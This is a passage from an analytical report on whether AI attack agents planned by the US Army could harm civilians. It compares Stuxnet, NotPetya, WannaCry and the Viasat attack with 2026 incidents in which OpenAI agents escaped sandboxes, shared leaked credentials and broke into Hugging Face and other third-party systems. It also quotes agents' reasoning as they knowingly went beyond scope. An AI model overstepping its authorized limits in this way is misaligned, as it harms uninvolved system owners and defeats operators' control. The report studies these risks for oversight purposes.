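Sanger's sources instead blamed an error in a new version, which let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online elsewhere, the worm did not detect that it had left Natanz and began copying itself around the world. One official suspected an Israeli modification, but Sanger could not establish who had introduced the error.

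Langner says this cannot be true. An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that spread the worm, so it could not infect a laptop. Stuxnet moved between computers on the same network or through shared USB sticks, and did not search the internet at random for new victims. It crossed borders because companies use private connections to link distant offices and contractors into one network. Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, quotes the same objection from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens's programming tools. Constantine also said that the worm "never was widespread", which is hard to reconcile with Symantec's count. He later acknowledged that he might have some details wrong.

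The contractor account has much better support. It fits both the code and the infection records, while the programming-error account relies on anonymous officials and includes a step that the code did not allow. But the records cover only about an eighth of the infections Symantec counted, so some copies may also have left Natanz on an engineer's laptop. The laptop could have caught the worm from another Windows computer at the plant without any programming error.

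The officials may have been describing Stuxnet's wider set of spreading methods as an error. The March 2010 version, which introduced several of these methods, accounts for 69% of the traced infections. When Sanger's article appeared, the Langner Group suspected that one of his sources was blaming someone else for the side effect of a design feature.

It is less clear whether the attackers expected the spread. Stuxnet sent the name and internet address of each connected computer to its servers, and Langner takes this as evidence that the attackers anticipated infections outside the target and accepted them. But Sanger reports that the spread surprised the White House, and that officials gave Obama hedged answers when he asked about damage outside the plant. Both accounts could be true if the programmers expected some spread and the president's advisers did not.

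The contractor account of Stuxnet's spread is more worrying for ECHOTRIBBLE than the programming-error account. Testers can look for a programming error before release, but a program can spread through contractors even when every part works as intended, because its designers don't know all the connections between the target's suppliers and everyone else.

### What the spread cost

Stuxnet installed drivers that hid its files and restarted it whenever Windows started, so owners had to find and remove it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the clean-up. If cleaning each of the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran took a technician one hour, the work would add up to about 20 working years. Microsoft also had to repair the flaws that Stuxnet exploited. The attackers made the worm's drivers look legitimate by using digital certificates belonging to two uninvolved hardware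 makers, Realtek and JMicron, and those certificates were revoked.

The attackers lost their secrecy. In 2007 someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version used so many rare break-in methods that it quickly attracted attention, and these were largely the methods that made it spread. Its spread abroad may not have exposed it, since Constantine points out that VirusBlokAda found it on computers in Iran. Langner believes that by then the attackers had become less concerned about discovery, and may even have seen some benefit in showing what they could do. An operator's priorities can change during a campaign, so the Army's wish for stealth would be a weak guarantee that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents stay few.

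Stuxnet's discovery also made its code available to everyone else. Langner lists techniques that others could copy, including taking over a controller while its normal program still appears to run and feeding operators false readings. He argues that a less ambitious attacker could use them without a state's resources, because power stations and chemical plants around the world run on similar equipment. Symantec expected few attackers to manage anything comparable, but it was referring to weapons as complex as Stuxnet, whereas Langner was considering simpler attacks on easier targets.

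### Which limits an agent could use

Of Stuxnet's safeguards, the expiry date would be the easiest to reuse in ECHOTRIBBLE. It needs only a clock, so it works on an air-gapped system and after the operator loses contact. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers could make it much shorter than Stuxnet's, perhaps days. They would have to enforce it in ordinary code that the AI model can't change, and make sure every tailored copy inherits it.

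The same applies to a cap on copies. Stuxnet's cap covered only one route, but an agent might choose among many, including some its designers hadn't considered, so a useful cap would have to count every copy, whatever its route. If the model writes new code for each device, as one reading of the laptop example suggests, it could also leave out the counter by mistake.

The target check did the most to prevent harm, and it would be the hardest limit to reproduce. Natanz had an unusual physical signature that the attackers could check for with a few exact tests. They also knew the plant in detail and, according to Sanger, rehearsed the attack on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. The everyday devices in the Army's laptop example have no such signature. If the operator describes the target in words and relies on the model to identify matches, the model's judgement replaces the exact tests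 and can be wrong.

Stuxnet also kept its damaging code in a separate payload, so a check before the payload ran covered nearly everything dangerous it could do to machinery. An agent has no such clear boundary, because it could do harm before it reached the step its designers had labelled the attack. To contain damage as well as Stuxnet did, its designers would have to put a check before every action that could disrupt a machine.

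## NotPetya, WannaCry and Viasat: attacks that hit civilians far from the target

Stuxnet checked whether it had reached the right plant before damaging anything. No comparable check is known in NotPetya or WannaCry, two worms that disabled computers across the world in 2017. A 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat did not use a worm, but it still cut off tens of thousands of civilian customers.

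### How NotPetya left Ukraine

NotPetya entered Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies there used to report their taxes. The attackers hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in the software, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by US Federal Reserve economists. *Precursor Analysis* (CyOTE, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory case study, records that customers began downloading the compromised update on 22 June 2017. The attackers released the destructive program five days later.

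Inside a company, NotPetya spread between computers using two tools. The first, EternalBlue, was developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many companies had not installed it. The second, Mimikatz, was already popular with hackers and finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. With such a password, NotPetya could also enter computers that had the fix, so one computer without it could expose a whole network.

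NotPetya then encrypted the computer's data and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Paying was useless, because the attackers had not designed the program to keep track of the decryption codes. They had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the cyber incident database of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The ransom demand was most likely a disguise for an attack meant to destroy data.

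In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called the attack part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. The Kremlin denied responsibility, as Fortune (2018) reported. In 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. No court has tried these accusations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

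NotPetya reached at least 65 countries. It had no known kill switch, so its victims had to rebuild their systems. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff handled most of its business by hand. NotPetya also shut down the computers, phones and gate system at Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey.

### Who bore the losses

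Crosignani and colleagues collected losses from NotPetya from company filings and press reports. The American drug maker Merck lost about $670 million in 2017. It had to halt manufacturing, research and sales, and could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FedEx lost $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express, where staff were still doing some work manually six weeks after the attack. Maersk lost about $300 million. The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated, which probably left the worm fewer routes to spread.

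The attack also hit Heritage Valley Health System, a western Pennsylvania group with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. It lost access to its most important systems, including those for surgery, cardiology and radiology, for about a week, and to its administrative systems for almost a month. The Justice Department described this as a threat to public health and safety.

NotPetya also harmed organisations it did not infect. For instance, it disrupted a dictation and transcription service that hospitals used from the software company Nuance. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of the victims' customers with those of similar firms and estimated the customers' loss at $7.3 billion, about four times what the victims themselves reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers, or on companies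 that bought from the affected customers.

Ukraine had most of the computers that NotPetya infected, but probably a small part of the financial loss. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but that figure probably describes infections rather than money. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts Ukraine's worst-case loss at 0.5% of its GDP, or around $560 million, which is less than 6% of the usual estimate of the worldwide loss.

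### Where the 10 billion dollars comes from

The White House mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage" in its public statement of February 2018. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired later that year. No calculation behind it seems to be public.

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of 24 costly cyberattacks and outbreaks since 1998, considers it the most credible estimate available. Johansmeyer adds that it became the standard partly because popular media used it, and that public estimates of such losses can be "notoriously unreliable". He once gave a figure of $8 billion himself, in what he describes as an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop.

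In a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer tried to trace NotPetya's losses and could account for about $4.9 billion, including $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data, and $1 billion for FedEx. Using the lower figures that Crosignani and colleagues give for these two companies reduces the total to about $3.2 billion.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
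| Crosignani and colleagues, direct losses | $1.8 billion | Eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia |
| Johansmeyer, traceable losses | $4.9 billion | Ukraine and named companies, partly from insurance data |
| Crosignani and colleagues, indirect losses | $7.3 billion | Lower profits at the direct victims' customers |
| White House assessment | $10 billion | Not published |

The two figures from Crosignani and colleagues add up to $9.1 billion, but this does not confirm the White House's number, because nobody outside the White House knows whether it includes customers' losses. The companies also raised their own loss figures after first reporting $300 million for FedEx and about $150 million for Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, according to Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. The public evidence supports a loss of several billion dollars, and the true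 total may well be near $10 billion, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

### Accident or accepted risk

Crosignani and colleagues write that NotPetya spread "inadvertently" beyond its original target. According to the CCDCOE, it was meant to spread only through internal networks, probably to make it more targeted. But a multinational's office in Kyiv may share an internal network with its headquarters in Copenhagen or New Jersey. The agent in the Army's laptop example looks for other devices on the same network, and that limit would be just as poor a guarantee that it stayed in one country.

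The infections inside Russia also suggest an accident. Johansmeyer names the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank among the victims, and the GRU had no obvious reason to attack Rosneft. His estimate of Russia's total loss, perhaps $245 million, is weaker evidence because it is little more than a guess. He applied Maersk's and Merck's losses, as a share of revenue, to the two Russian companies, and counted only a fifth of the result because both had kept operating. He acknowledges that the fifth is arbitrary. He then added an allowance for about 18 smaller victims.

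Other facts suggest that the attackers accepted the risk. They entered through software that foreign companies in Ukraine also used, and their malware spread automatically and did irreversible damage. It had no known check for a computer's country or owner. Even a crude time-zone check would have spared most machines in Denmark and the United States, though not those in countries that share Ukraine's time, such as Finland.

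The attackers probably didn't set out to stop Maersk's ships or infect Rosneft, but they could easily have foreseen that the worm would leave Ukraine, and they released it anyway. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which fits this reading. No public document or testimony from inside the GRU has established what the attackers intended.

### WannaCry in England's hospitals

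Six weeks before NotPetya, on 12 May 2017, WannaCry locked computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. The apparent aim was money. The United States later blamed North Korea, and Johansmeyer lists the attack as a North Korean operation. Like NotPetya, WannaCry used EternalBlue, which let it enter unpatched Windows computers without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

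WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and infected 595 family doctors' practices, although the NHS was not its specific target.

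WannaCry affected patients with planned appointments most. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total, including operations, at 19,494. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. WannaCry also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total.

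NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but this depended on trusts recognising and reporting harm from delays, and such harm may appear only months later. When the National Audit Office reported in October 2017, the NHS had not calculated the cost of the disruption, and no NHS organisation was known to have paid the ransom.

Forty-six of the 80 affected trusts were not counted as infected. Some shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no timely central advice. Others could not get patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust. A worm can therefore interrupt care at a hospital it never enters, so counting only infected computers would understate the harm.

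The infected trusts could have protected themselves. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. But NHS Digital could not force them to. It had inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Some hospital equipment, such as MRI scanners, was harder to protect because it could contain an old version of Windows that only the manufacturer could update. Anderson's worry about organisations without security staff therefore also applies to large ones that have such staff but can't patch every machine.

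### A kill switch that worked by luck

WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address before it locked a computer, and stopped if it got a response. The address did not exist until the evening of 12 May, when Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed it in the code and registered it to track the infections. He did not know that registering it would stop the damage.

The National Audit Office reports that 29 of the 34 infected NHS trusts were in the north of England or in the Midlands and East region. NHS England believed this was because WannaCry reached them early in the day, before the kill switch took effect. The NHS later found another 21 trusts with computers that had tried to contact the kill switch's web address but had not been locked. Some may have escaped because of the kill switch, while others may have contacted the address during their own security work.

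The switch did not unlock computers that WannaCry had already locked, and it couldn't help a computer that couldn't reach the address. An agent on an air-gapped system couldn't reach such an address either. Anyone could also have triggered the switch by registering the address. An army would hardly want an enemy to be able to stop its weapon that easily, so it would probably need a switch that only its own operators could use.

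### The reuse of a state's tools

WannaCry also shows that even if an agency keeps its own operations on the intended systems, its tools can leak and others can use them in attacks that spread. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's EternalBlue tool and published it in April 2017. Within about ten weeks, North Korea and Russia had used it in worms that did damage around the world.

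ECHOTRIBBLE could fail in the same way if a thief took the software from the Army or its contractor, or if an adversary recovered a copy from a device. Deleting the software from the device after the task would make recovery harder, but it would not protect the originals. An expiry date would not help much, because anyone with the code could remove the date.

A stolen agent might stay useful for longer than EternalBlue did. Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue from working on any computer where it was installed, although NotPetya could still enter with a stolen password. No single patch would stop an agent that can choose among many methods or find new flaws. But attackers already have agentic hacking tools, as CISA's bulletin describes, so stealing the Army's agent might add little to what they can do. It would add most if the Army's version contained secret exploits or was much better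 at staying hidden.

### Viasat: spillover without a worm

The attack on Viasat began about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attackers aimed to interrupt service on KA-SAT, a satellite that provides internet access across Europe. In May the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) identifies Ukraine's military as the probable main target.

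Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how attackers entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to a private network from outside. From there they reached the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems, and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. The overview does not describe any program that copied itself from one modem to another.

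The Viasat attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat says the attack did not affect government users that it managed directly, but MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that Ukraine's military immediately lost communications. Both could be true if Ukrainian forces were using the consumer service.

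The customers included operators of 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, later wrote that the turbines were in Germany and had malfunctioned. Enercon said in a statement, published by the wind-energy site Evwind, that they were in central Europe and kept producing electricity in automatic mode. Enercon had lost most of its ability to monitor and control them remotely. The turbines had a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, so a further fault could have mattered, but the attack itself did not take that capacity off the grid.

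On 22 March, nearly a month after the attack, 618 wind farms still could not be accessed remotely, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Enercon announced in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* that it had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by 19 April. Its technicians replaced hardware at some sites, while other wind farms switched to mobile phone networks, Modern Power Systems reported. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) confirmed that the attack had disrupted maintenance.

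The modems were not physically broken, and Viasat says a factory reset could restore them. It had still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March because that was the quickest way to reconnect people. The British government, however, quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands of terminals could not be repaired. The difference mattered little to customers waiting for a new modem, but the technical report is the better source on the modems' condition.

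A limit on copying would not have contained the Viasat attack. To limit the damage, the attackers would have had to target fewer modems. A system for managing customers' modems normally identifies each one, so they could probably have targeted many of the ones in Ukraine, though Viasat's account leaves this uncertain. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that gained access to a similar system could also disable thousands of devices from one machine. Limits on its scope would need to cover the devices its commands affect as well as the computers it enters.

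### The four attacks compared

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya | WannaCry | Viasat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended target** | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Ukrainian companies, banks and government | Apparently any computer whose owner might pay | Probably Ukrainian military communications |
| **Means of spread** | USB sticks, local networks, engineering files | Software update, then EternalBlue and stolen passwords | EternalBlue, over the internet and internal networks | None; commands from a central management system |
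| **Target check** | Detailed check before the main payload ran | None known | None known | Unclear how the attackers chose the modems |
| **Stopping mechanism** | Expiry date; limit of three infections per USB stick | None known | Web address that worked as a kill switch | No worm to stop; modems needed a reset or replacement |
| **Civilian harm** | Clean-up of about 40,000 computers outside Iran; no known physical damage there | Billions of dollars in losses; a US hospital group lost key systems for a week | About 19,494 cancelled NHS appointments; disruption in at least 100 countries | Tens of thousands offline; 5,800 turbines without normal remote control |

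The number of machines an attack reaches is a poor guide to the harm it does. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but did far less known harm to bystanders than the Viasat attack, which Enercon says affected roughly 30,000 satellite terminals. The harm depended more on what the program did on each machine and how much the machine's owner relied on it.

None of these attackers used an AI agent. The cases show how harm can reach civilians through networks and shared services, but not whether an AI model would choose its targets more carefully than the attackers did.

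### Why these cases cannot give a rate

States rarely announce secret operations that stayed on target, and the victims may not notice them or may prefer to keep quiet. But an operation that stops hospitals and ports soon attracts investigators and journalists, so the public record heavily overrepresents failures of containment.

The public cases alone don't show how often self-spreading weapons escape, because weapons that stay contained can also stay secret. Suppose three have escaped and become public. The escape rate is 60% if states have released five in total, but only 1% if they have released 300.

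Some spillover also stays hidden, so the known cases can undercount it. Chevron disclosed its Stuxnet infection two years after finding it, and a small company might never learn which program had crashed its server. Johansmeyer notes that smaller events tend to get little public attention, and that researchers with classified or private data might reach very different conclusions from his.

He nevertheless argues that governments worry too much about spillover. Only three of the 24 events in his data were offensive operations: WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha, a 2002–03 worm that he attributes to India. Even NotPetya, which he considers the closest case to a worst outcome, cost Russia and the other affected countries too little to matter much to their national economies. His data run to 2025 but include no offensive operation after 2017.

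This is good evidence that economic catastrophes from such attacks are rare, but much weaker evidence that civilians are safe, because Johansmeyer included only events with losses of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Neither Stuxnet nor Viasat is among his three events. A week without surgical systems at one hospital group would also barely affect a country's GDP, however serious it was for the patients.

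The attackers' identities also limit the comparison with ECHOTRIBBLE. Governments attribute the three attacks in this section to Russia and North Korea, which apparently took few precautions to protect bystanders. Of these three and Stuxnet, only Stuxnet is attributed to the United States, and it had the strictest known target check. That may reflect American caution or a wish to keep the sabotage secret, and one operation is too little evidence to tell which.

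No comparable state attack seems to have been first disclosed in 2025 or 2026. The newest evidence is Johansmeyer's 2026 estimate of NotPetya's cost to Russia, made almost nine years after the attack. If harm to an attacker's own country can go uncounted for that long, the lack of newer cases is weak evidence of how many operations have stayed contained.

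## AI agents that broke into systems nobody had told them to attack

NotPetya and WannaCry followed rules that people wrote in advance. In 2026, AI agents given tasks as ordinary as looking up school statistics broke into other people's computers, or tried to. Biddle began the article on ECHOTRIBBLE with such cases and wrote that the Army wants to harness "that exact technology".

Four cases are documented well enough to compare. They involve the AI company Hugging Face, the software library RubyGems, an Australian Medicare portal and the US Education Department. In all four, the evidence points to agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, though it is stronger in some cases than in others.

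### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. The breach of its systems began in tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model, never meant for release, carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to exploit a piece of test software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test software was the only thing OpenAI had told them to attack. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability.

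The agents exceeded their scope in stages. The sandboxes could fetch software packages through a server inside OpenAI. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on that server, and then found a way to reach the internet through it. One of the first to try had been asked only to complete a spreadsheet, but it couldn't open the linked files it needed. On 8 July, agents in the hacking tests got online through the same server. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tests. Two days later, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.

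Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. According to a longer technical report from OpenAI, they eventually ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together). They went from one restricted program to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, through a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's own alert came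 on 19 July and concerned its internal systems. Its staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team saw agents using the notes and the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. After the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package server on 4 July, OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents got online again the next day.

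*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to keep most agents apart, but once the agents could exchange notes, a password or technique that one found was available to all the others. Press accounts tend to describe a single agent. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), for example, says "an OpenAI agent" escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

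### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems distributes free packages of code for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May its maintainers suspended new registrations because bots had uploaded more than 500 junk packages, some carrying exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. A day later they expected to keep registration closed for another two or three days. They described the event as spam and a "DDoS attack", meaning a deliberate flood of traffic. The count later rose above 2,000, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

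Four months later, three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, publicly linked the uploads to OpenAI. Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also used the same tricks to fetch the same kinds of files as agents that had taken over some disused wikis, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. Willison finds this last point the most convincing.

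The agents were apparently doing research. Many of their packages used RubyDoc, a site that builds documentation for Ruby code, to collect public data from British government websites. But the agents also tried to steal API keys, the credentials that let a program act on a user's behalf. It is unclear whether they obtained any, and the flaw they used went unfixed for another two months.

*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign. A day later, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company was still investigating. The case against OpenAI is circumstantial but strong. If it is right, the maintainers were correct that they were under attack in May, although nobody had ordered the attack.

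### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

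After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare portal, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

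OpenAI told Services Australia, which administers Medicare, about the breach on 10 September. The public learned of it two weeks later, when Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. The government may have caused part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI does not seem to have published a technical account like the one on Hugging Face, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent got past a security control or found restricted files that someone had left open.

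### The Education Department, June 2026

One day before the Medicare breach, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website that publishes civil rights data about schools. One request contained a basic SQL injection, text meant to trick a database into ignoring its filters, but it failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the research lab Transluce, found traces of the requests in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent them (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The researchers matched the requests to a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors for each victim of race-related bullying.

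Transluce does not confidently attribute a similar attempt on Library and Archives Canada to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) applies this doubt to "these attempts", as if it also covered the US Education Department. For the Education Department, the researchers point out that more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and that 99.6% of those fit the test question. Anyone could add such a tag, so it does not prove who ran the agents. But OpenAI is the most likely operator, because it has disclosed that its models interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports.

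Cable and colleagues found no instance in their data of agents obtaining anything that was not already public, although the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) sounds like it describes a leak. They told the department on 25 September, and a spokesperson said it had seen no impact on its services.

### The assigned task by a forbidden route

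| Case | Assigned task | Bystanders' systems the agents used | Time until someone connected it to AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit test software | A customer's application on the cloud service Modal, a stranger's storage account, a screenshot service | Days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI |
| RubyGems | Apparently research with British public data | RubyGems and RubyDoc | 4 months, publicly |
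| Medicare portal | Health research | None reported | Up to 84 days, when OpenAI told the agency |
| Education Department | Apparently a test question about schools | Arquivo.pt | Up to 100 days, when Transluce told the department |

In every case the agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned task by a route nobody had authorised. None is known to have mistaken one system for another. The Hugging Face agents knew where they were and went there because they expected it to help. A target check would not have stopped them, because they attacked other machines only as a step towards completing their task. Any limit on ECHOTRIBBLE would have to cover every system the agent may use, including those it only passes through.

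The third column is relevant to Anderson's question about the path an agent will take. In three of the four cases, agents sent their traffic through services unrelated to the task. A Modal customer had left an application open without a password, and an agent took it over as a base for attacking Hugging Face. As far as is known, these bystanders suffered little damage, apart from RubyGems, which had to turn away new users. But the agents worked out for themselves that they could relay traffic through strangers' machines, as human hackers do.

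OpenAI's investigation also suggests that agents are most likely to stray when they can't complete their task. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 hacking tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have had no solution. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. A military agent could face the same situation if its target had moved, gone offline or sat behind an air gap. Unless its designers gave it a point at which to give up, it might look for increasingly remote ways to succeed.

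Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that could not confirm that its target was disabled might keep attacking for a similar reason.

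This has also happened outside laboratories. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) published a notice about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change. The harm was trivial, but it affected someone who had no part in the request.

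### Whether the agents knew

Krueger's claim that AI systems have "knowingly" attacked unintended targets is correct about Hugging Face. While using the stolen credentials, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." It called this "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. Another agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. A third then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

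These agents had written down that Hugging Face was outside their task before the attack went further, so it matters little here whether a language model can know anything in the human sense.

OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and those passages do not show how many of the roughly 1,200 agents recognised the problem. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what led to its actions. Investigators with access to all the logs could find out how often agents noticed a boundary and stopped, which would be at least as useful to the Army as the cases where they continued.

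The other three cases do not settle the question. One RubyGems package contained a comment calling its own code a "malicious crawler", which suggests that the agent recognised what it was doing, but a code comment is weaker evidence than the agent's reasoning would be. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt on the Education Department, agents tried several odd values in the same field. Cable and colleagues say that the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. The agents may have been looking for a way past the filters or working out how the site numbered the states. The public record on the Medicare portal has too little detail to tell a deliberate breach from a misunderstanding about what was open to everyone.

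### How far the comparison with a military agent holds

Several differences favour the Army. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and was running with reduced safeguards. ARCYBER could choose a less persistent model, rehearse on a copy of the target network and reject any agent that tried to leave it. Its agents might also have less reason to leave. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers, but an agent sent to disable a particular server usually has to reach that server, so breaking into an unrelated company would help only if the agent needed a password or a way in. Army agents running on a small model might lack the skill to do what OpenAI's did.

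Other differences make a military agent more dangerous. When OpenAI's agents gained control of Hugging Face's clusters, they used it to search and copy, although they could probably have shut machines down. If an agent built to disable its target similarly entered a third party's network, it could disable the systems there.

The Army would also have to give up a common safeguard, the filters that companies selling AI models use to block requests that look like hacking, because an offensive agent could not work behind them. It would need a filter that allows an attack on the target but blocks the same attack on anyone else. Current filters struggle with even simpler distinctions. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the break-in, the filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2,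 a model they could run on their own machines.

An agent that hides and deletes itself would remove much of the evidence that exposed these cases. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and Transluce relied on pages that a public archive happened to keep. Nobody had built OpenAI's agents to hide, yet the company took months to tell agencies of two governments what the agents had probably done, or never told them. The delay also weakens Eubank's statement that no ARCYBER agent has strayed, because an operator may not know what its agents have done.

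Deleting an agent might not remove the danger. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. If an ECHOTRIBBLE copy crashed before it could clean up, another intruder could use what it left behind to get in.

Finally, OpenAI could stop its agents. The models apparently stayed on its own computers and controlled Hugging Face's machines through small scripts that fetched new orders every five seconds. Once OpenAI shut down the tests, the scripts had no source of new orders. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that carried its own model into an isolated network would not depend on outside computers in this way. None of the four cases is known to have involved an agent copying its own model to a victim's machine, so they are much stronger evidence that agents leave their scope than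 that copies of them spread.

### The missing number of uneventful runs

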